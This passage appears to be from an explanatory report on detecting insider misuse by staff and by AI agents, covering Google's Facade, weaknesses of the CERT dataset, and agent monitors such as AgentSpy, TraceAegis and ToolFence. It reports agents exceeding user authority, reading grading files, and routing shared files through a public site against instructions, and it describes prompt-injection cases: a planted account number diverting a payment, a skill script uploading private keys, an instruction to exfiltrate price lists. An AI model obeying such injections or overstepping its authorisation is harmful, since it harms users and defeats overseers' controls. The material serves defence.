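The second combination is the suspicious one. The patent lawyer's group accounts for nearly all use of the file the lawyer used, so the lift there is very high. A detector that looked only for rare events would still rank the lawyer as most suspicious, because that combination has nine events and the account managers' has ten. An unusual job or a little-used file is therefore not enough to make an event suspicious.

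The training produces this ranking because swapping people at random creates combinations at the rate expected by chance. If the software invented one million events, an account manager would appear with the chip plan about 100 times among the invented events but only 10 times among the real ones, so the networks would learn to give that combination a high score. A chip engineer would appear with the plan about 50 times among the invented events and 900 times among the real ones, so that combination would get a low score.

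Kantchelian and colleagues prove this for an idealised model. Let ℓ be the function that penalises wrong scores during training, and α the weight of the invented events. The best score w for a combination then satisfies

α ℓ′(w) / ℓ′(−w) = P(a, c) / (P(a) P(c))

The left side falls as w rises, so a combination with a higher lift always gets a lower score. Changing α alters the scores but not their order. The proof assumes perfect training and a finite number of possible actions and contexts, so the real networks only approximate this ranking.

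Badly chosen descriptions can ruin the training. If the descriptions of both the action and the person contained the caller's username, the networks could identify every invented event by checking whether the two names matched. They would then give every real event a score of zero, including a theft. To catch such shortcuts, the researchers test the model on people and resources left out of its training.

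### From unusual events to suspicious people

Suppose auditors ask Ines's whole team to look up old tax files. Each read looks strange for an account manager, but a team that does something strange together usually has a business reason. Facade therefore discards a suspicious event if enough people with similar colleagues used similar resources at about the same time. The researchers assume that an attacker will find it much harder to compromise several people than one, which is also why some rules require two people's approval. Several dishonest members of one team might get past this filter.

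Facade then gives each person a score for the past seven days. It groups similar actions into clusters, takes the highest score in each cluster and adds these together:

g(A, c) = Σ max f(a, c)

Here A is the set of the person's actions, the maximum is over the actions in one cluster, and the sum is over all clusters.

Suppose Ines opens 200 pages of an unfamiliar internal website, each scoring 0.5. A thief opens a chip plan (0.9), a salary table (0.8), a security report (0.9) and 197 ordinary files that score 0.05 each and form four clusters.

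| Method | Ines | Thief |
|---|---|---|
| Add all scores | 100 | 12.5 |
| Average all scores | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Take the highest score | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Add the highest score from each cluster | 0.5 | 2.8 |

Adding all the scores gives Ines a high total just because she is busy, and averaging them lets the thief's ordinary work offset the suspicious actions. Using only the highest score ranks the two correctly but leaves out the variety of the thief's interests, which is the strongest sign that something is wrong. Clustering takes that variety into account, though an extra action can sometimes rearrange the clusters and lower the total.

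### The test with fifteen volunteers

To test Facade, fifteen Google employees spent two weeks under supervision looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. Most were software engineers, and all knew the company's internal tools. Their targets were a media-sharing platform, AI research, a future hardware product and security research. They used their own credentials and chose their own methods, but didn't take any data out of the company.

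Investigators identified 980 attack events in the logs: 258 involving documents, 36 involving database tables and 686 HTTP requests or RPCs. The researchers had trained the model on a year of logs ending 90 days before the exercise. They calculated how many of the highest-scoring events or users an analyst would have to audit to reach the attacks. Because attacks are rare, the share of events audited nearly equals the false positive rate.

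| What analysts audit | What they find |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 0.0003% of events | The highest-ranked attack event |
| 0.001% of events | 4 of the 980 attack events, all aimed at the hardware product |
| 0.01% of events | Events from three of the four targets, including almost 10% of those aimed at the hardware product |
| 10 people a day, less than 0.01% of the workforce | 3 to 4 of the 15 attackers |

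The lowest false positive rate, 0.0003%, is for detecting only one of the 980 events. Detecting four, a recall of 0.4%, raises the rate to about 0.001%. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that one detected event is enough to start an investigation that can uncover the rest, and that many of the other events were innocuous, such as looking somebody up in the staff directory. This is a good reason to accept low recall for single events, but recall for attackers was also low, with ten audits a day missing 11 or 12 of the 15.

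Even a tiny error rate creates a lot of work at Google's scale. The simplified logs contain about 10 billion events a year, or 27 million a day, and 0.0003% of that is 82 events a day. The researchers found that continuously auditing single events took too much work, so they also rank people.

Ten audits a day for two weeks is 140 audits, and about one in 40 reached an attacker while fifteen attackers were active at once. Ordinary weeks would presumably have far fewer attackers to find. The calculation also assumes that analysts recognise every attacker they audit. The researchers report that, outside the test, Facade uncovered several serious and previously unsuspected events in its first weeks of use, but they don't say how many attacks it has missed since.

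Google has published the code but not the trained model. At the same audit rate, the illustrative organisation's analysts would examine at most one of its 5,000 staff every two days. We don't know whether they would find a similar share of attackers, because the organisation would have far less training data.

### Old models, contaminated logs and blind spots

Facade's performance barely declined as the model aged. At false positive rates below 0.01%, where the detections happened, models whose training data ended 90, 180 and 365 days before the exercise performed about as well as one whose data ended immediately before it. Google updates the descriptions of people every day, so an old model still receives current information about who works with whom.

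The assumption that past logs are harmless can also be slightly wrong. The Facade paper tested this by copying the attack events into the training data and labelling them harmless. With up to four copies of each, analysts could still find some of the attack by auditing one event in 100,000. With up to 16 copies, they had to audit one in 10,000. With 256 or more, Facade did worse than chance. An occasional theft in the past logs therefore wouldn't stop Facade from detecting the next one, but hundreds of similar thefts might.

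Facade was weaker on HTTP requests and RPCs, which matters for anyone who wants to monitor APIs. It usually identifies an HTTP resource by server name, and an RPC by the service and function called. Reading one customer's invoices and reading another's could therefore count as using the same resource, whose history would include everyone who has ever called that function. The filter for events shared by colleagues reduced false positive rates more than twentyfold at the low end. Without it, analysts auditing one event in 10,000 would have found none of these attack events. An organisation that logs the object of each call could try using the customer number as the resource, but the researchers didn't test this.

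The model also can't replace a baseline for call volume, which would detect a thousand requests to the same resource. To save computing time, Facade keeps only one action per person and resource in each two-hour period, so it would treat those requests as one.

Facade is least able to detect theft of data that people use in their own work. If Ines copied her own customers' records to sell them, her activity would look normal because account managers use those files. Facade might have missed Williams's thefts for the same reason. Google relies on other defences against this kind of theft.

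An attacker could try to look like a member of the target's team, for example by arranging meetings with its members, but this would attract attention. Opening the same file repeatedly lowers its score, but the first read still scores high. Facade excludes service accounts and AI agents because they have no meetings or managers to describe them by.

### Why results on the CERT dataset transfer poorly

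Companies rarely share logs of real insider attacks, so most researchers use simulated ones, usually the CERT dataset created by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and ExactData. *The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviews 131 peer-reviewed studies that used it. *Bridging the Gap*, by Glasser and Lindauer, two of the dataset's creators, presents synthetic data as a practical answer to the shortage of real data and discusses its limitations. At least one later paper, *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026), mistakenly calls CERT a "real enterprise" dataset.

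Release 4.2 covers about 1,000 simulated employees over 17 months. Its logs record logins, removable devices, websites, emails and files. Seventy of the employees are insiders who carry out scripted attacks.

The main problem with CERT is that its harmless employees are too predictable. Its creators generated ordinary behaviour by random sampling, and Kantchelian and colleagues point out that real employees' behaviour varies far more. A detector tested on CERT will therefore probably raise more false alarms in a real company than it did in the test.

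The CERT dataset also leaves out much of what happens in a modern company. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) notes that it lacks workplace chat, proposed code changes and suspicious activity at the login service. *Chimera* (2025) says that such datasets often lack network traffic and records of programs' requests to the operating system. The Chimera project's page, *Dataset and Source Code*, reports that existing detectors had an average F1-score of 0.99 on CERT and 0.83 on the project's own data. F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect. Chimera's data are also simulated, so the drop shows only that CERT is an easier test.

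The way researchers use CERT can make detection even easier. In *Mask-Based Window-Level Insider Threat Detection for Campaign Discovery*, Cain and Beadles (2026) trained a neural network to reconstruct the hours in which a person is normally active. Days that the network reconstructs badly get a high anomaly score. At one threshold, the detector found a substantial share of the malicious days with no false alarms.

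But Cain and Beadles used only employees who carry out an attack at some point, so that the detector would have to recognise changes in a person's behaviour instead of differences between attackers and other staff. About 13% of the six-day periods in their data contained malicious activity. They acknowledge that a real organisation doesn't know in advance whom to include. The "zero false alarms" result therefore doesn't show how many alarms 5,000 mostly honest employees would cause.

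Canale tested the same detectors on CERT and on real data. On CERT, baselines for each person found 89% of the insiders, with 291 false alarms a day. The real data were 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, during which a red team (authorised testers acting as attackers) broke into accounts. On these records, the baselines found 37% of the attacks, with 32,000 false alarms a day, because real users logged in to unfamiliar machines so often that the attackers hardly stood out. With a limit of 100 false alarms a day, none of the six detectors in the CERT comparison found any of the red team's activity. Another detector, which had an extra neural network, found some through a single alert.

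This comparison is not entirely fair, because the Los Alamos data contain only logins while CERT has several kinds of log, and because a red team using other people's accounts behaves differently from a dishonest employee. Still, a gap this large is a good reason not to rely on CERT results when buying a detector.

An organisation can run a better test with its own logs. In *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues inserted fictional misuse into records of real people's activity, so the harmless part of the data was real. In Google's exercise, real employees also carried out the attacks. A smaller organisation could ask a few volunteers to do the same for a week.

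### New staff, job changes and fairness

A new employee has no history, so a volume baseline has to start with the team's average and gradually give more weight to the person's own behaviour. One simple way is to treat the team's average as ten days of the person's own history. If the team averages 42 records a day and the newcomer averages 60 in his first five days, the baseline is (10 × 42 + 5 × 60) / 15, or 48.

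Facade can score new staff immediately because it relies on their colleagues instead of their past calls. New staff have a manager and a cost centre on their first day, but they build up lists of colleagues from meetings and code reviews later, so the early scores are probably less accurate.

Job changes cause a different problem. If Ines moves to the purchasing department, a baseline of her customer reads will be useless, and her first reads of supplier contracts will look suspicious. Facade adapts as her manager and meetings change, again without retraining. But if she then opens old customer files to help her successor, her score may rise for a legitimate reason. Analysts should see the date of her transfer beside the alert. They shouldn't ignore all alerts during a handover, because files from the old job are easiest to take then.

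A detector may also flag people for who they are rather than what they did. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) trained language models to predict the text of each employee's daily record in CERT and gave high scores to days that the models predicted badly. The records included each employee's job details and simulated personality as well as their activity.

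Angdembay measured how often the main detector scored an insider's malicious day higher than one of the same person's normal days. By chance this would happen half the time. It happened 68.4% of the time when the score included the personal details, and 85.1% when it included only behaviour. The usual evaluation hides this difference because it compares days from the whole workforce, and 99.53% of those comparisons are between different people.

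In theory, this problem affects Facade less, because an unusual job doesn't in itself produce a low lift. Google also checks whether certain categories of employees appear too often in the final results, but Kantchelian and colleagues don't report what these checks found. To protect privacy, Facade uses only information about staff that is already visible inside the company. It leaves out private meetings, personal accounts and general web browsing. Google explains the method to its staff but keeps the model's weights and the data about individuals private.

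This bias check takes longer in a smaller organisation because it runs fewer audits. If night staff make up 5% of the workforce, ten audits a day should produce about 180 audits of night staff in a year, and 300 would clearly need an explanation. At one audit every two days, the expected number is nine, and even 14 could be chance. The illustrative organisation might need several years of results to tell whether its detector was unfair to night staff.

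## Building baselines for AI agents

Facade, which describes people by their colleagues, could not score any of the illustrative organisation's 2,000 agents. Kantchelian and colleagues believe that their training method might work for agents, but they regard how to describe an agent as an open question. Sharad is more confident, and argues in *The Insider Threat That Doesn’t Sleep* that there is "no new discipline to invent", because an organisation that logs what its agents do can find misuse with the behavioural analytics it already has.

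Sharad writes for Splunk, which sells such analytics, and the article promotes training sessions at a Splunk conference. But Sharad concedes that judging agents by human standards can cause many false alarms, and that treating them as ordinary automation can hide real anomalies. Both sides therefore accept the usual procedure of collecting logs, choosing what to measure, learning what is normal and flagging departures from it, but they disagree about whether anyone yet knows what to measure for an agent.

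### Why human baselines don't fit

Most of the information that makes a person predictable is missing for an agent. Ines has colleagues who open similar files, but her reminder agent has no such peers. A call under her name at 3 a.m. is suspicious because she works from nine to five, but a scheduled agent may do all its work at night. Her job changes every few years, while an agent's job can change with the next prompt. Ines might ask the agent that drafted reminders on Monday to compare supplier contracts on Tuesday.

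Staff change jobs one at a time, but if 600 of the organisation's agents use the same language model and its developer releases a new version, all 600 may start behaving differently on the same day.

Agents vary even when the prompt stays the same. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, measured this by running 77 tasks three times each with three models. They listed the commands, files and internet hosts that each run used. For each of these three types of resource, they calculated the similarity of runs a and b as

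sim(a, b) = Σ min(pₐ(r), p_b(r)) / Σ max(pₐ(r), p_b(r))

Here pₐ(r) is resource r's share of the uses in run a, and the sums cover every resource of that type. If one run makes three quarters of its connections to one website and a quarter to another, and a second run splits its connections equally between the same two sites, the similarity is (0.5 + 0.25) / (0.75 + 0.5), or 0.6.

With OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, three runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.60 across the three types, while sets that included runs of another task averaged 0.30. Across all three models, repeated runs of one task were more alike than mixed sets in 92.2% of comparisons. Software can therefore learn an agent's usual patterns, though these vary considerably between runs. The test was fairly easy, because the researchers chose the other task to be as different as possible. A hijacked agent may be harder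 to detect, since it may do nearly all of its proper task and add one harmful step.

Odd behaviour was common in successful runs too. The researchers examined 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed the task's tests. In 16 of them, at least one run did something unrelated to the task, such as searching the web without being asked or reading the files used for grading. So an unusual action by an agent is weak evidence of an attack.

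Some agents are easier to model than people. In *Catching rogue AI behavior with identity-aware analytics*, Lu, Johnson and Kumar give the example of an agent that summarises support tickets every three hours and behaves much more consistently than a person whose prompts and hours vary. An organisation can also put an agent through repeated trial runs, which it can't do with an employee. It could run the reminder agent 200 times on invented customers to get a rough baseline before giving the agent its first real credential.

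### Spending limits that follow each agent

Lu and colleagues work on a simple baseline for the network company Cloudflare, which launched it on 5 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare launches Identity-Aware AI Gateway to track who is using AI* (2026). People and agents send their requests to language models through Cloudflare's gateway, which records the cost of each session. For every account, the software finds the 95th percentile of session costs over the past 30 days, the amount that only 5% of the account's sessions exceed. It flags a session that costs c if

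c > 2 × (the account's 95th percentile) and c > (the organisation's 99th percentile)

The second condition sets a minimum sum of money, so that nobody has to investigate a jump from one cent to five dollars. In Cloudflare's own traffic the minimum was $200. With that figure, the rule would treat some imaginary accounts like this:

| Account | Its 95th percentile | New session | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
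| Ticket agent | $5 | $50 | No, below $200 |
| Engineer with heavy usage | $300 | $500 | No, less than double |
| Research agent | $90 | $400 | Yes |

The first row matters because Lu and colleagues use a $50 session by an agent that always spends $5 to show why fixed limits fail, yet their own rule would not flag that session in Cloudflare's traffic. Most agents at the illustrative organisation do small, cheap jobs, so they might never reach the rule's minimum, however strangely they behaved.

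The baseline also adapts quickly to an attack. An agent that runs 20 times a day has 600 sessions in 30 days, so the top 5% is 30 sessions. If an attacker made every run expensive, the high cost would become the agent's new 95th percentile after about a day and a half, and the alerts would stop.

Cost is a poor measure of misuse. Reading a secret contract costs about as much as reading a harmless one, and a script that copies 3,000 records may need only one request to the language model. According to Cloudflare's product documentation, *User Insights*, all requests without an identity count as one anonymous user, which brings back the problem of shared credentials. The product raises alerts but does not block requests.

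An organisation could apply the same kind of rule to its API logs by counting records read, customers affected, refused calls and tools an agent has never used before. Ratios would probably work better than totals. The reminder agent makes about 100 calls for 40 overdue accounts, or 2.5 per account. At the end of a quarter it might make 225 calls for 90 accounts, which is the same ratio and no cause for alarm. If it made 600 calls for 40 accounts, the ratio would be 15, and an analyst should find out why.

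### TraceAegis and the order of tool calls

An agent can misuse its access without making more calls than usual, for example by doing things in the wrong order. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, built a detector that learns the normal order. They tried it on an agent for a clinic, which reads a patient's description of symptoms, chooses suitable departments and fetches a checklist from each. The detector works as follows:

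1. A gateway records the input, output and order of every tool call. The detector doesn't need the agent's prompt or reasoning.
2. Software sorts the tools into levels according to how early they appear in past runs. Looking up symptom keywords comes first, analysing the description second, and the departments' checklists third. Tools that can appear in either order share a level.
3. The software splits each run into short sequences. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety produces one sequence that ends at orthopaedics and another that ends at psychiatry, so it doesn't matter which checklist the agent fetched first.
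4. A language model summarises past examples of each sequence as a rule, such as "pain in the knee or arm leads to orthopaedics".
5. For a new run, the detector checks whether each sequence has occurred before. If so, it checks whether the contents satisfy the rule.

A run that fetched a checklist before looking up the symptoms would fail the check on order. A run that sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would pass the order check but fail the check on contents.

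Liu and colleagues created 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for the clinic's agent, and the same numbers for an agent that submits purchase requests. Half of the abnormal runs contained an unfamiliar sequence and half a familiar sequence with the wrong contents. The researchers compared TraceAegis with language models that judged the runs without its rules:

| Detector | Clinic: precision | Clinic: recall | Purchasing: precision | Purchasing: recall |
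|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 94.0% | 77.7% | 95.0% | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with TraceAegis | 96.7% | 96.3% | 93.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B alone | 59.2% | 76.0% | 98.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B with TraceAegis | 72.2% | 93.3% | 76.7% | 71.3% |

TraceAegis raised recall in every case but sometimes lowered precision. The short sequences contributed most. Removing the levels used to create them lowered DeepSeek-V3's F1-score for the clinic from 0.965 to 0.756.

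The published precision, recall and accuracy for the clinic are consistent with each other only if the test used about as many normal runs as abnormal ones. In that case, the best detector's false positive rate was about 3.3%. At that rate, the illustrative organisation's 40,000 daily agent runs would produce about 1,300 false alerts a day.

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a working agent that looks for software vulnerabilities at a technology company. Authorised attackers created 140 abnormal sequences, and the detector found 132 of them, or 94.3%. This is a recall figure, so it doesn't measure how many normal runs the detector would flag. In one attack, hidden instructions in a configuration file from a public code project made the agent write its report before testing the code. They also replaced an ordinary web address with a script that opened an outside connection.

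This method suits agents with a fixed procedure. An agent told to "sort out my week" has no usual order of tool calls, and any agent will produce unfamiliar sequences after its developers add a tool. The detector also lets new examples add relationships between tools but never remove old ones, so an attack hidden in the early logs would count as normal behaviour until somebody rebuilt the baseline without it.

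### A study of metadata and content

The metadata log described earlier is cheaper and more private than a log of full prompts and responses. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested how much worse a detector performs without the content. Its main data were 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones from RAS-Eval, a set of 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. In 81.9% of the attacks, the attacker changed both what the agent sent to a tool and what the tool returned. The attacker changed only the tool's output in 11.1% of attacks and only its input in 7.2%.

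Zavrak represented each session as a network of tool calls, with links between consecutive calls and between calls that appeared to share data. The metadata version described each call by its tool name, a digest of its arguments and the length of its response. The content version used embeddings that captured the rough meaning of the arguments and response.

The study's main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every alert threshold. AUROC equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen attacked session higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

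| Information | Detector | AUROC with shared tasks | AUROC with separate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Graph neural network (GAT) | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | Graph neural network (GAT) | 0.992 | 0.891 |
| Content | Best graph neural network (GraphSAGE) | Not reported | 0.917 |
| Content | Tree ensemble (XGBoost) | Not reported | 0.975 |

A tree ensemble, which combines the answers of many small decision trees, did best without using the links between calls. A plain neural network without those links reached 0.896. Most of the useful information was therefore in the text.

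The two right-hand columns differ only in how Zavrak divided the data. When training and test sessions shared tasks, a detector could recognise a task from its tools without learning what an attack looks like. Sharing tasks raised the AUROC by 25.8 percentage points for metadata and 10.1 for content. Anyone buying a detector should therefore ask whether the vendor tested it on tasks it wasn't trained on.

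Even the better-designed test may have been too easy. The harmless sessions came from eight language models, but every attack targeted the same one, glm-4-flash. A detector could score well by recognising that model's style. If the harmless sessions were spread evenly over the eight models, a detector that recognised glm-4-flash perfectly and used no other information would have an AUROC of about 0.94, higher than the best graph neural network's score.

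Zavrak checked part of this problem by training a classifier to identify harmless glm-4-flash sessions from their metadata. Its AUROC was 0.41, worse than guessing, so it doesn't seem possible to identify the model from metadata. But the high scores came from content, and Zavrak acknowledges that content might identify the model. Comparing attacked and harmless sessions from glm-4-flash alone would answer the question, but the data contain too few harmless ones.

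Attacks also outnumbered harmless sessions by more than six to one. This makes precision look far better than it would be in practice, though it doesn't in itself change the AUROC. The tree ensemble flagged 92.7% of attacks and 7.1% of harmless sessions, so about 99% of its alerts would be correct at this ratio. If attackers affected 4 of the illustrative organisation's 40,000 daily runs, the same detector would probably flag all or nearly all of those 4 runs, but it would also raise about 2,800 false alerts a day. Each test contained only about 120 harmless sessions, too few to measure the very low false positive rates such an organisation needs.

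The best AUROC fell to 0.784 on ATBench, a second dataset with about equal numbers of harmless and attacked sessions. Zavrak attributes the drop to shorter sessions and subtler attacks.

The detector needs the complete session, so it produces a result only after the agent has finished. Zavrak presents it as a tool for audits and investigations. It could have helped explain the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds, but it couldn't have prevented it. A version that scores unfinished sessions is possible, though the study didn't test one.

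An employer that wants to protect its staff's privacy still faces a hard choice between monitoring metadata and monitoring content. As a compromise, the gateway could score the text as it passes through and store only the score. Analysts would then have less to examine after an alert, but the organisation wouldn't have to store everyone's messages.

### Comparing each call with the task

Attacks that changed only a tool's input were the hardest for Zavrak's detector to find. In one test, a graph neural network detected 36.8% of them, compared with 86.9% of attacks that changed both input and output. Replacing one file name or account number barely changes the meaning of a call, but a changed account number can send a payment to a thief.

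Checking the call against the task can catch such a change. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a 2026 survey, classes this as monitoring that interprets a run in light of its goal, and separates it from detectors that look for explicit signals in an agent's behaviour.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. The agent also reads a planted message that gives a different account number. It then calls the expected payment tool with the expected amount but the wrong recipient.

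Before an agent starts, ToolFence has a separate language model read the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, but nothing an attacker could have written. The model lists the tools the task needs, the effects each may have, the order of the steps, how often the agent may take each one, and where each important value must come from. Ordinary software then checks every call against this list. If the task is to pay a bill, the software allows one payment to the recipient in the bill and refuses a second payment or a payment to an account number planted by an attacker. If the agent needs a step that isn't on the list, another isolated model decides whether the user's request justifies adding it.

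In tests on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks and attacks, ToolFence reduced the success rate of attacks on the model Qwen3-max from 21.2% to zero. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell by 2 percentage points. In the timed runs, the agent took 1.63 times as long with ToolFence.

A task check needs no history, so it works on an agent's first run and after a model update. Its alerts are also easy to understand. An analyst learns far more from "the recipient didn't come from the bill" than from an anomaly score of 0.93. An employer can't easily use the check on people, since Ines doesn't write down why she opens each record.

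The check depends on a clear request. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes PAuth, which turns a request into exact rules for each service. When the researchers reworded 100 tasks precisely, PAuth allowed all of them without asking the user anything. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) reports that with the original wording, PAuth allowed 71 and needed the user's approval for the others.

PAuth also blocked all 634 malicious calls in the test. But according to *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, each blocked call produces a permission dialog, so the protection depends on the user reading it and refusing.

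Agents can drift from a task even when no one is attacking them. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is supposed to buy ingredients and goes on to make purchases the user never authorised. Recognising this drift requires judging the whole run, and doing so accurately remains an open problem.

Such drift may be common. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) analyses 6,864 runs in which agents could either stay within the user's authority or exceed it. Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded it in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The agents that asked may have differed in other ways, so asking may not explain the lower rate. The test deliberately kept unauthorised routes open, so the rates in ordinary work could be much lower. Even so, many alerts from a task check will probably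 involve an overeager agent and no attacker.

### Recording what an agent's programs do

A gateway can monitor only the calls that pass through it. If an agent runs a script on its own machine, the agent's log may show one successful command, even if the script read forty files and sent them to an unknown recipient. AgentSpy finds such activity in system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a host. It records system calls from outside the agent, and covers both the agent and every program the agent starts.

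Bühler and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that checks academic references. The agent loads a skill, which is a folder of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of task. An attacker has added an instruction to the skill telling the agent to refresh a cache before reporting. The script supposedly meant for this uploads the user's private keys to an outside server, then checks the references as expected. The agent's log contains one harmless-looking command, but the system calls show a program opening a private key and connecting to an unapproved host.

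AgentSpy's security check uses fixed rules instead of a baseline. It raises an alert when a program reads stored credentials, changes files outside the agent's working folder, runs software from an untrusted location, gains extra privileges, or connects to an unapproved host.

The rules were tested on five tasks with malicious skills, each run five times with the harmful instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and AgentSpy detected 14 of these. It raised no alert in the other 32 runs, which is encouraging, but with so few runs the false positive rate could still be as high as about 9%.

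All four missed attacks were the same backdoor. The script added a malicious destination to the project's settings, so that the agent might later send its code there. The script made this change inside the agent's own folder without a network connection, so it broke none of the rules.

The rules' success is consistent with *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which found through expert interviews that hand-written descriptions of known threats have usually worked better than generic anomaly detection. But one interviewee considered anomaly detection the best way to find threats nobody has seen before, and the missed backdoor shows why fixed rules aren't enough. The same interviewee warned that a sufficiently advanced AI system could also evade anomaly detection by imitating normal behaviour.

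System calls can't replace API logs. They would show that Ines's agent connected to the customer database, but not which customer's record it read, because the connection is encrypted. They are most useful for agents that write and run code. The organisation can record them only on machines it controls, so it can't record them for an agent hosted by an outside company.

### When many agents change together

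Facade filters out suspicious events that several similar colleagues share, on the assumption that an attacker would struggle to compromise them all. This filter seems unsafe for agents that share a model, but that is an inference. Google doesn't use Facade on agents, so nobody has tested the filter on them.

Suppose 60 of the organisation's purchasing agents use the same model and read the same supplier's web page, where an attacker has planted an instruction to send the current price list to an outside address. If only one agent obeyed, its call would stand out, but if all 60 obeyed, the filter would discard every event because 59 similar agents had done the same thing.

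The filter's assumption holds only if the callers fail independently. If each agent had an independent 1% chance of obeying the instruction, five particular agents would all obey it only once in 10 billion attempts (0.01⁵). But agents that run the same model, have similar instructions and read the same text are not independent. Whatever makes one of them obey may well make the others obey too, so all five could fail almost as often as one.

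Agents can also adopt the same unauthorised workaround with no attacker involved. Bühler and colleagues describe a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which several agents were building a spreadsheet together and had instructions to use only local files. A fault prevented them from reading each other's files, so they exchanged the spreadsheet through a public file-sharing site. A filter that treats behaviour as normal when several agents share it might not have flagged this.

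Without the filter, though, a new model version or a renamed tool could set off hundreds of alerts in an hour. Grouping similar events would be safer than discarding them. For example, if 60 agents contacted a new address, the analyst would receive one alert listing what they had in common, such as their model version, software and the page they had all read. If the filter must discard some events, it should count agents that share a model or have read the same text as one caller.

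Administrators can introduce planned changes in stages to make their effects easier to interpret. For example, they could give a new model version to 30 of 600 agents and keep the other 570 on the old one for comparison. If refused calls rose from 1% to 4% among the 30 and stayed at 1% among the rest, the new version would be the likely cause. The 30 agents would also supply the first data for a new baseline before the others switched. Staging requires control over when the model changes, so an organisation that rents its models should ask for a fixed version where the provider offers one.

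## Choosing alert thresholds and adding rules and decoys

A baseline gives each call, run or person a score, and the organisation must decide what score is high enough to justify an analyst's time. The right threshold depends on both how rare misuse is and how good the detector is.

### Why most alerts are false

Let N be the number of events in a day and b the share that are harmful, called the base rate. A detector with recall r and false positive rate f raises rbN true alerts and f(1 − b)N false ones. Precision is the number of true alerts divided by the total, so N cancels out:

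precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Suppose 10 of the illustrative organisation's 10 million daily calls are misuse, so b is one in a million, and the detector catches a tenth of the misuse.

| False positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100,000 | 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.00001% | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Kantchelian and colleagues use the figures in the second row, 0.1% of 10 million events, as their example of a workload that would soon lead analysts to ignore alerts.

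People tend to overlook the base rate. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) illustrates this with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive.

Better recall alone can't fix low precision. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, perfect recall would raise precision from 1% to 9%, with 10 true alerts among 110. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth instead would also give 9%, but with only 11 alerts to investigate, and further cuts would raise precision further. Accuracy, the share of events that a detector classifies correctly, doesn't help in choosing a detector, because one that never raised an alert would classify 99.9999% of these calls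 correctly.

### Scoring principals instead of calls

The organisation could score each of its 7,000 principals once a day instead of scoring every call. If the ten harmful calls come from two principals, the base rate rises from one in a million calls to one in 3,500 principals. With the same 10% recall and 0.1% false positive rate, analysts would get 7 false alerts a day and a true one every five days. Precision would be 2.8%, compared with 0.01% when scoring calls.

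But keeping the false positive rate at 0.1% is harder for principals, because each makes about 1,400 calls a day. Suppose each harmless call had an independent 0.1% chance of looking suspicious, and the detector flagged everyone with at least one suspicious call. It would flag 1 − 0.999¹⁴⁰⁰, or about 75%, of the harmless principals every day. The daily score therefore has to summarise a principal's behaviour, as Facade's does by grouping similar actions.

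A daily score also arrives too late to stop a quick attack, so the organisation still needs to check individual calls that take actions such as deleting a database.

### Setting a threshold from an alert budget

Suppose the organisation's analysts have five hours a day for these alerts and each alert takes half an hour. The alert budget is then 10 a day, which allows a false positive rate of about 0.14% for principals or 0.0001% for calls. An administrator can set the threshold in four steps:

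1. Score all 7,000 principals for each of the past 30 days, which gives 210,000 scores.
2. Sort the scores and find the 300th highest, since 30 days at 10 alerts a day is 300 alerts.
3. Use that score as the threshold for the next two weeks without changing it.
4. Count the alerts, and adjust the threshold if there are too many or too few.

Setting a threshold in advance controls the average number of false alarms but not the number on any particular day. When Canale fixed thresholds in advance for a budget of ten false alarms a day, the best detectors averaged between 8.7 and 11.0, but each exceeded ten in two to four of the seven test periods. Analysts could instead investigate the ten highest scores every day. This always fits the budget, but it wastes time on quiet days and may miss a serious case on a busy one.

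Staff and agents should have separate thresholds, because otherwise a few erratic agents could fill the whole list. The thresholds also need revising as the organisation grows. When Canale multiplied the simulated company's people and traffic by ten, one detector's recall within the same budget fell from 62% to 32%. An organisation that adds thousands of agents but no analysts should expect a similar drop in recall.

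*User Profile Based Anomaly Detection*, a set of slides by Lei He dated 30 May 2019, describes a Microsoft detector that monitored the engineers who ran Office 365's data centres. Every two minutes, it compared each engineer's last six hours of activity with a profile of their past logins, elevated permissions and commands. The team set the threshold to produce five alerts a week, and the detector averaged about that many after its launch in late 2018.

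### Rules for known misuse

A rule raises an alert whenever a call meets a fixed condition, regardless of the caller's usual behaviour. Useful rules for the organisation would include these:

- an agent's token arrives from an address outside the platform that runs agents;
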